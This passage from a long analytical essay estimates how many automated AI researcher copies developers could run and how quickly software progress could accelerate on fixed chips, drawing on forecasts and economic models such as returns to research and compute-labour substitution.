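For early 2027, Dean forecasts 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model running on 400,000 H100e. Each copy would write 230 tokens a second, more than six times the speed assumed above. To show why running copies faster reduces their number, he describes two extreme ways to use 1,000 hypothetical future chips, each with 100 times the arithmetic capacity of an H100, 200 times its bandwidth and 17.8 terabytes of memory.

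To run the most copies, the company puts the whole model on every chip. The parameters take up 5 terabytes, and the KV caches of 440 copies, at about 20,000 tokens each, take up another 11. The chip has to read all 16 terabytes to write one token for each copy. At 720 terabytes a second, it can do this 45 times a second, so the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

For the highest speed, it spreads the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on them. The KV caches are then tiny, so the ten chips together read about 5.3 terabytes for each token, which they can do roughly 1,350 times a second. But the 1,000 chips then run only 1,000 copies, and their total output is 1.35 million tokens a second instead of 20 million.

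Giving up more than 90% of the output for speed could still be worthwhile, because some problems have steps that must be done in order, and adding copies doesn't make those steps go faster. In this example, a fast copy would finish in a day what takes a slow one a month. Dean guesses that a developer would value speed and the number of copies about equally through 2027, then lean towards speed as additional copies become less useful.

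His figure of 300,000 copies assumes something between these extremes. For example, if the company spread each model over four chips and ran 300 copies on each group of four, the company's chips would together read 12.5 terabytes for each token. They can read 2,880 terabytes a second, which gives 230 tokens a second.

However, this calculation covers only memory. At 230 tokens a second each, 300,000 copies would write 69 million tokens a second. A model that used all 10 trillion parameters for each token would need about 20 trillion operations per token, or 1.4 × 10²¹ a second in total. At their peak, 400,000 H100e can do about 0.8 × 10²¹ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic and perhaps twice that in 4-bit. Even in 4-bit, writing alone would take 86% of the peak, which is more than the 65% that Epoch AI found in practice, so nothing would be left for prefill.

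The forecast therefore looks too high for such a model, but not necessarily for a sparse one like Kimi, which uses about 3% of its parameters for each token. With 400,000 H100e and a model ten times the size of Kimi, the method used for OpenAI above gives about 860,000 copies at 35 tokens a second with 25,000-token inputs, or 71,000 with 128,000-token inputs. Dean's number of copies is between these two, but his copies are much faster, so their total output is more than double that of even the higher estimate.

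He expects 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second on 1 million H100e by late 2027. Much of that increase comes from shrinking the model to 2 trillion parameters without making it less capable, which is software progress rather than new chips.

### What agents cost to run today

Prices also give an estimate of how many chips an agent needs, and they suggest the lower counts are more realistic for today's best models.

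OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August the company's median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. For every workday of human labour, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, those 24.8 hours measure running time, not work done, and include agents that other agents started.

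If a tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600, the average across all researchers was at least $940 a day. Dividing that by 24.8 agent-hours per researcher per day gives a price of at least about $38 per agent-hour. If half of that is profit, the computing cost is $19. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was paying around $1.70 an hour per H100e, so a running agent would take up about 11 H100e.

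An experiment at Anthropic gave a figure in the same range. Nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours on a safety research problem and used about $18,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is $22.50 per agent-hour, or about 13 H100e per agent at the same rate. If half of the $22.50 was profit here too, each agent would have used between 6 and 7 H100e.

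With 7 to 13 H100e per agent, 6% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could run about 8,000 to 16,000 agents. This estimate is crude because the real profit margin could be much higher than half, and Anthropic's total may include the cost of experiments, in which case agents need fewer chips. But the result is close to the 19,000 copies in the table for a large model with long inputs, and far below 2 million. To run millions of copies on 6% of those chips, OpenAI would need a capable model that uses far less compute per copy than the ones its researchers use now.

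OpenAI's current use is well within even the lower estimate. At 11 H100e per agent, 1,000 researchers each running one agent would use 11,000 H100e, less than 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* finds that median use in its research teams rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day by November 2026.

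### What a copy is worth

Dean treats 230 tokens a second as about 20 times the speed of human thought, so a copy writing 35 tokens a second would think about three times as fast as a person. It could also work 168 hours a week instead of 40. By volume of text, one copy would therefore do the work of around 13 people, and 19,000 copies the work of almost 250,000. This is a poor measure of research, because it depends on a copy's thoughts being as useful as a researcher's.

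OpenAI's records of its own agents show that they are still far from that. The agents write code, fix technical problems and monitor training runs, but very little of their output is high-level planning. Researchers still choose the questions and judge the results. Over the six months to July, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. A researcher who has to step in that often can't supervise a hundred agents, however many the chips can run.

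The agents are getting more reliable. In OpenAI's November update, they completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Performance varied a lot with the type of work. Udinmwen reports a 79% success rate for checking training runs, but agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

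Outside tests show that models can complete long pieces of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on a benchmark of long tasks, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. This was near the limit of what METR could then measure without new tasks.

A success rate near 50%, like the one OpenAI found for shorter tasks, is less of a handicap for AI copies than for employees. If a computer can check the answer, a developer can run ten copies and keep one that succeeds. If each attempt is independent and has a 50% chance of success, all ten will fail about one time in a thousand. Running more copies can therefore make up for unreliability in this kind of work, though it uses more computing.

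Running more copies would probably help less with inventing something new. There is often no quick way to tell whether a new idea is good, and a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same idea.

Anthropic's nine agents are a partial counterexample. They worked on an open-ended problem, proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the project was meant to close, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But the agents had a score to improve, so their task was closer to a benchmark than to deciding what is worth studying. Reproducing other people's work is also largely solved. According to Anthropic, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later.

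Even the best current models do less well on ordinary professional work. In a November test, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*Our latest work*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch AI's index.

Another approach is to ask whether a company that uses many copies develops AI faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this with unusual access to the company. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

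Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the central estimate is right, today's agents are already worth a lot as a group, even though humans still direct them. Anthropic itself estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026).

Extra labour doesn't speed up progress in proportion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double, partly because experiments would still take time and computing power. By that guess, if AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, agents are already multiplying its staff's labour several times over, and going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 would bring much less than ten times the progress.

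### Customers want the same chips

Customers already want more computing capacity than AI developers can supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. Two rough measures of demand, the number of tokens Google processes and an estimate of the total for all providers, have been growing about tenfold a year.

At the end of 2025, total capacity was still sufficient. All providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, most of them probably input, while the GB200 and GB300 chips alone could generate 6 billion output tokens a second at medium input lengths. The shortage would appear with agents that have long inputs. Epoch AI calculates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000-token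 inputs, the same chips could supply only 500 million. Automated researchers would compete for this long-input capacity.

These estimates mix large and small models, and providers have changed their prices over the same period, so the gap between demand and supply could be smaller than it looks. But companies are behaving as if the shortage is real. Anthropic has cut customers' quotas during peak hours and offered them incentives to use its models at other times.

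Revenue growth also supports this. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Better models may increase the pressure. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that they make more kinds of work worth paying for, so the model that would be most useful as an automated researcher is probably also the one customers want most.

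The chips are the smaller part of the cost. At $1.70 an hour, 6% of OpenAI's end-of-2025 capacity costs about $1.6 billion a year and 50% costs about $13 billion. A developer that diverted half its chips from other uses would still have to pay for them while earning much less revenue. It could probably sustain that for a few months if it had cash or patient investors and believed a far better model was close, but sustaining it for several years would be much harder.

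A developer can also find chips for research without cutting customers off. It can run research agents at night, when customers use less, as the peak-hour quotas suggest. It can also move everyday users to smaller models, which Epoch AI expects to happen anyway as large ones become more expensive. In Dean's split for early 2027, serving customers takes 20% of the chips. If a smaller model could serve them with a quarter of those chips, the developer would free 15% of its total capacity, two and a half times what Dean sets aside for automated researchers.

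## How fast software could improve with no new chips

A developer would gain more from moving chips to research if that research improved its software quickly. The speed of improvement also determines how long a takeoff lasts, and so whether it is over before the supply lag ends.

### How progress speeds up or fades

One turn of the software loop goes like this:

1. Automated researchers find an improvement, such as a way to run their own model with half the computing power.
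2. The developer runs twice as many copies on the same chips. If the improvement makes training cheaper instead, the developer trains a more capable model.
3. The larger or better workforce looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easiest ideas are gone.

Each round of software progress increases the number of automated researchers but makes further progress harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a made-up example to show how these effects offset each other. The chips initially run one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the number of researchers the chips can run. Each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and 1.5 times as many in the other.

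| Researchers at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions, so each doubling needs more papers than the last. If the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. If the number grows by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and in theory an unlimited number of doublings fits into eight months. If the number exactly doubles, progress neither speeds up nor slows down.

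The returns to software research, or r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the tripling version, the total number of papers written so far also roughly triples with each doubling of efficiency. Tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so r is 1 ÷ 1.6, or 0.63. In the other version, r is 1.7. If extra researchers help in proportion to their number, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

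Software progress that slows over time can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation cuts the doubling time to 30 days. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, so all five doublings together improve software 32-fold in about ten weeks. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the same improvement takes ten months. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that even this slower improvement is in the same range as a year of AI progress today, including the gains from new chips.

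### Estimating r from past research

Nobody has measured r for automated researchers, so the estimates rely on data from human researchers. The basic method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson find that efficiency typically grew 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7%. That would put r at 4, though they advise treating this result with particular caution.

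Their best evidence is on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the number of researchers publishing in the field and got a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, but most of those programs have little in common with today's AI.

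Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Improvements made after training and gains in what models can do could each double r, which suggests a range of about 1 to 4. But past researchers also had more computing power every year, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario without that growth. They put the chance of an accelerating takeoff on fixed hardware at 30% to 60%.

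Newer estimates are no more conclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) get central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The whole 90% range lies above 1 only for language models. They measure research effort by counting papers in each field, but they distrust the count. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea that owes a lot to image recognition, so the language-model total leaves out the work behind it.

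Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimate r from OpenAI's own inputs. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold a year, while the efficiency of training language models grew threefold a year. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96, very close to the threshold. But this measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also benefits from.

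The threefold figure is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several estimates, including one from Ho (2026) of tenfold a year for all software improvements combined. Using tenfold in the same calculation raises r from 0.96 to 2.

Past progress may also be a misleading guide to r on fixed hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some apparent software progress was possible only because the number of chips was growing. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. This dependence on chip growth would make r lower on fixed hardware, but most estimates also leave out improvements made after training, which would make it higher. Ho and Whitfill calculate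 that a shortage of experiment compute could cut all their estimates by two-thirds, to below 1. The next section is devoted to this objection.

### A simulation with the chips held constant

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a simulation to estimate odds from these uncertainties. The simulation begins when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The developer gets no more chips after that point. Forethought runs the simulation repeatedly, drawing four numbers at random each time.

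| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of efficiency, in years of recent AI progress | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The estimated speed-up is only eightfold for 900 times as much labour because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and have to share the same chips for experiments. A simple economic model and a survey of five AI researchers gave higher figures for software, between 10 and 28 times. Forethought chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

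Its median for r starts from the image-recognition estimate and goes through five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Researchers can improve models after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware arrives for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
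| Returns worsen before full automation | 1.2 |

Each step is a judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. The first step doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the other steps give an r of 0.6 and progress fades. Forethought also gives a separate estimate of 1 to 2 that ignores gains in capability, but it also leaves out the last three reductions.

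How far software can improve before reaching its limits is even more speculative. Forethought assumes that training the first AI able to do all the research takes about 10²⁸ operations, and that a human brain does about 10²⁴ while growing up. AI training could therefore become around 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought guesses that human learning is between 10,000 and 10 billion times less efficient than it could be, partly because people live too briefly to learn from much data. It counts each tenfold gain as one year of progress at the recent pace. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit, so progress eventually slows even in runs where it accelerates at first.

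These are the resulting odds, which Forethought rounds to one figure because the inputs are so rough:

| Progress on fixed chips | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The "years" are years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. Forethought assumes that half of that progress came from better software and half from more computing power. When the chips are fixed, all progress has to come from software, so three years of overall progress take six years' worth of software progress. If software had really been responsible for two-thirds of recent progress, the same six years' worth would equal four years of overall progress. For scale, Forethought notes that three years separated GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

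The one-year odds depend less on r than one might expect from the debate about it. To fit three years of progress into one, software has to improve at six times its recent pace, and 60% of draws have an initial speed-up above that. Ten years in one requires a factor of 20, which 17% of draws exceed. These percentages almost match the shares of simulation runs that achieve each result, so the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade must roughly cancel out over a year. Acceleration matters more over four months. Fitting three years of progress into that time requires an average factor of 18. Only about a fifth of runs start that fast, but 41% make three years of progress in four months.

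Chan and colleagues assume no initial jump and start from today's pace, with training efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Using the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, they find that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as now. Those nine doublings would have taken 40 months at today's pace, which Forethought's conversion puts at about 1.7 years of overall progress, so most of the 17 months would not look much like a takeoff. The formula then fits infinitely many further doublings into less than two months, which is impossible, so Forethought needs a limit.

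Both calculations treat software as a single quantity. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help more with some parts of the work than with others, and that this would cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts one process's use to almost nothing but cannot improve the other, the run still needs about half the original computing power, and the spurt ends.

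### The time needed to train each new model

Even if ideas come quickly, the developer may need about three months to train a new model that uses them. If every generation took that long to train, the developer could produce only four a year.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers can make training runs shorter. If better methods make training 30 times as efficient, a developer can use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before. Any number of runs then fits within 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they all fit within eight months. Progress accelerates more slowly this way, because some of the efficiency gains go into saving time.

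Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two methods to estimate how much retraining would slow acceleration. On its central assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the length of a training run requires one more doubling, for a total of six, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer. When Forethought adds this version of retraining to its main simulation, the odds hardly change.

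The other method is a spreadsheet model that starts with training runs at a fixed length and software progress already about ten times as fast as today. It gives much longer delays. The table shows how many months pass before modelled progress becomes infinite or, in practice, reaches some limit.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
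|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The two methods give different results because the first assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, well before AI does all of the research. The spreadsheet describes a developer that automates its research suddenly, while its runs still take three months. Forethought concludes that a takeoff of under ten months is unlikely in this case, unless large gains come from changes that need no new training run, such as giving a model better tools or making it cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues also see these changes as a possible way to avoid the delay, but say it is unclear how much they can achieve.

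A shortage of good data could slow software progress further. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought accepts that once AI is better than human experts, it can no longer improve by learning from their work and would have to produce better data itself. Forethought expects this to slow a takeoff without stopping it, since models trained by trial and error already produce some data that is better than what humans produce. Chan and colleagues think AI research suits this kind of training because an agent can test a change and quickly see whether it worked. In a field like biology, feedback is slower and costs more.

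### Three takeoff lengths

AI speeds up research before it can do all of it, so a takeoff has no obvious starting point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this partial help is already enough to make progress accelerate without more staff or chips. They calculate that each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for that to happen. The gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Both numbers are back-of-the-envelope estimates, but the gain has been growing. Forethought also ran a version of its simulation in which the speed-up builds over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32% in that version, partly because it uses more optimistic values for r and the limits.

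The simplest way to compare a takeoff with the supply lag is to measure time from when AI can do all of a developer's research. For takeoffs of three months, one year and three years, the table shows how fast software would have to improve, on average, to deliver a given amount of overall progress.

| Length of takeoff | Pace needed for 3 years of progress | Pace needed for 10 years of progress |
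|---|---|---|
| Three months | 24 times the recent pace | 80 times |
| One year | 6 times | 20 times |
| Three years | 2 times | About 7 times |

A three-month takeoff is possible, but it would require either an initial speed-up near the top of Forethought's range or r well above 1. Most of the gains would also have to come without long training runs. The simulation's 41% chance of three years of progress in four months therefore looks too high, unless developers have already learned to train leading models in weeks.

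One year is a reasonable central case for achieving three years of progress. This requires a pace a little below Forethought's median for the initial speed-up, so the result would be much the same if r were somewhat below 1.

A takeoff could take three years if full automation only doubled the pace of software progress, or if every generation of models needed a long training run. Doubling the pace of software progress would keep AI advancing about as fast as it has in recent years even without new chips, and any new chips would add to that.

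## Whether research would run short of experiment compute

A takeoff that fits three years of AI progress into one needs software to improve about six times as fast as it has recently. Automated researchers could supply far more than six times the labour, but they would have to test their ideas on chips that human researchers already fully use. If most ideas are of little use until somebody has trained a model with them, the extra researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

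Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, one of whom said there was already a backlog of experiments that more labour would do little to clear. Experiments also take most of the compute that developers devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, broadly defined as training that never fed directly into a public product.

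Automated researchers could design better experiments, but ideas get harder to find, so each further gain takes more testing. Sceptics of a software-driven takeoff expect progress on a fixed stock of chips to slow once the experiments are about as good as they can be.

### A ceiling on the pace

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. Tom Davidson's note for Forethought on compute bottlenecks applies it to AI research:

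pace of software progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour, human or automated. K, L and the pace all equal 1 today. The weight α measures how important compute is at present. When α is 0.5, adding 1% to compute helps as much as adding 1% to labour.

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well compute and labour can replace each other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

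When ρ is negative, even unlimited labour brings only a limited pace:

1. Hold compute at 1, so that the compute term stays equal to α.
2. Increase labour. A large number raised to a negative power is small: at ρ = −0.4, a thousandfold increase in L shrinks L^ρ from 1 to 0.06.
3. As labour grows without limit, its term vanishes and the pace approaches α^(1/ρ).
4. With α = 0.5, this ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 6 times today's pace, at ρ = −0.4. At ρ = −0.2 it is 2^5, or 32 times.

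The table applies the formula with equal weights and fixed compute.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 2 times the labour | 100 times | 900 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 7.7 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 30 | No ceiling |

At ρ = −0.4, a developer could not quite make three years of progress in one year, however many researchers it ran. At ρ = −0.2, it could do so with a hundred times the labour. That increase is realistic, since 6% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could run perhaps 19,000 copies of a large model, each writing as much text as 13 people. But making the same progress in three months would require 24 times today's pace, which at ρ = −0.2 would take more than a million times the labour.

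These figures don't account for ideas getting harder to find. Near the ceiling, research effort has almost stopped growing, so each improvement takes longer than the one before.

### An estimate borrowed from factories

Epoch AI made the best-known version of this objection. It knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated σ between labour and capital there at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that a software-driven takeoff would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

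Davidson was unsure how Epoch AI got from σ to the tenfold figure, and reconstructed the argument as the sixfold ceiling above. That ceiling limits how fast software improves, while the tenfold figure concerns how much it improves in total. A developer improving software at five times today's pace would pass a tenfold improvement if it kept going for long enough.

Davidson mentions other economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on AI and jobs in developing economies, cites a later estimate from Oberfield and Raval that puts the elasticity of substitution at 0.5 to 0.7. That would put the ceiling between 2 and 5, but the paper warns that their figures concern ordinary capital, not AI.

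Davidson thinks such estimates provide little evidence about AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, while a takeoff would multiply labour by thousands or more. In the table, doubling labour gives a pace between 1.33 and 1.41 for every value of ρ, so a small error in the data could lead an economist to the wrong value. With 900 times the labour, the pace differs by a factor of 15 across those values.

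He also points out that estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because businesses invent new methods to make better use of an input when it becomes abundant. This might take a factory decades, but Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research within days or weeks.

I think his reply about the quality of labour is stronger than his reply about quantity, but only under a condition that the formula doesn't show.

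Factory data measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best instead of its median. More recently, Cunningham and colleagues report a test at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. But the formula counts a cleverer researcher as more labour, which is subject to the same limit. The reply therefore works only if good judgement replaces experiments more readily than additional researchers do.

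Davidson also argues that the relevant input to research is the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets researchers run twice as many experiments of a given capability on the same chips, so experiments and research labour both grow during a takeoff. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, such as those that use 1% of a developer's compute, and that their number doesn't grow with efficiency. Davidson responds that this number has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, but algorithmic progress did not slow down.

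He considers any ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts those below 30, because unlimited brilliant labour could improve every part of the software, stop unpromising experiments early and learn more from small ones. Little of this has an equivalent in a washing-machine factory. His view is a judgement about AI research rather than a measurement, and he accepts that a sceptic could disagree.

Finally, some improvements, such as better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), need few large experiments. If one way of improving AI remains available, a compute shortage that slows the others matters less.

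Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. By Forethought's conversion, 100,000-fold growth is about five years of AI progress.

He adds that the exact value within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But it matters sooner when comparing the length of a takeoff with the supply lag. With 900 times the labour, the pace is 10 at one end of his range and 30 at the other, which could be the difference between a takeoff of a year and one of a few months.

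### How scarce compute is already

The ceilings also depend on the weight α. A reader commenting on Forethought's note objected that Davidson and Epoch AI both assume labour and compute are in balance today, which would be a remarkable coincidence given that compute has grown much faster than labour.

The reader imagined a company with today's chips but only one slow researcher, Bob. Bob could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only about four times as fast as he does. But real companies already move far faster than Bob would. History raises a similar problem, because experiment compute has grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and research labour by three or four. If the two were strong complements, one should by now be nearly worthless without more of the other.

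Davidson accepted this as evidence for a ρ above −0.2 in the simple version of the formula. He defended equal weights by arguing that both inputs must still be valuable, because companies pay very high salaries for talent and their researchers keep asking for chips. He also noted that the objection is weaker if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown by orders of magnitude.

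The ceiling on the pace of research is sensitive to α, the weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending at frontier developers. If companies spend their money where it helps most, α is also about two-thirds. Raising α from one-half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 times today's pace at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 times at ρ = −0.2. Reaching six times today's pace at ρ = −0.2 would then take about 120,000 times as much labour, instead of 100 times. If α is only one-third, the ceilings rise to 16 and 243 times today's pace, respectively.

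### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies instead of factories. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of compute and how much of it was used for research.

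Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. In that case:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

If the relative price of labour doubles, σ is 2 if companies quadruple their compute per employee and zero if they change nothing. Whitfill and Wu get a σ of 2.58 on the raw data, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes and removes the ceiling.

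They then replace raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The result reverses depending on which price is used. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, yet wages fell as a share of spending. Companies were buying so much more computing that it must have been replacing labour. But the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than computing got cheaper. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

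Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates in several ways, including these:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of the threshold. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's pace. That ceiling is too high to matter early in a takeoff, but the difference between the two estimates shows how much the finding of strong substitutes depends on the price data.

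A more serious problem with the estimate near zero is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one-third as large as training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments has been constant, which makes it hard to learn from the data how companies trade off researchers against experiments. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments also implies a very different ratio, although it uses a broader definition.

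A σ of exactly zero is also hard to reconcile with recent experience. METR tentatively attributes most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI assistance, but with perfect complements, that assistance alone should have achieved nothing.

Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including experiments, is not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

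### What the two estimates imply for new chips

Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions under which a takeoff could accelerate without limit with a fixed stock of chips. In their model, the speed of improvement is proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is software quality and F is research effort. φ reflects whether ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for duplicated work.

If σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. Automated researchers can then substitute for missing chips, so stopping new supply would do little to slow a takeoff that has already begun.

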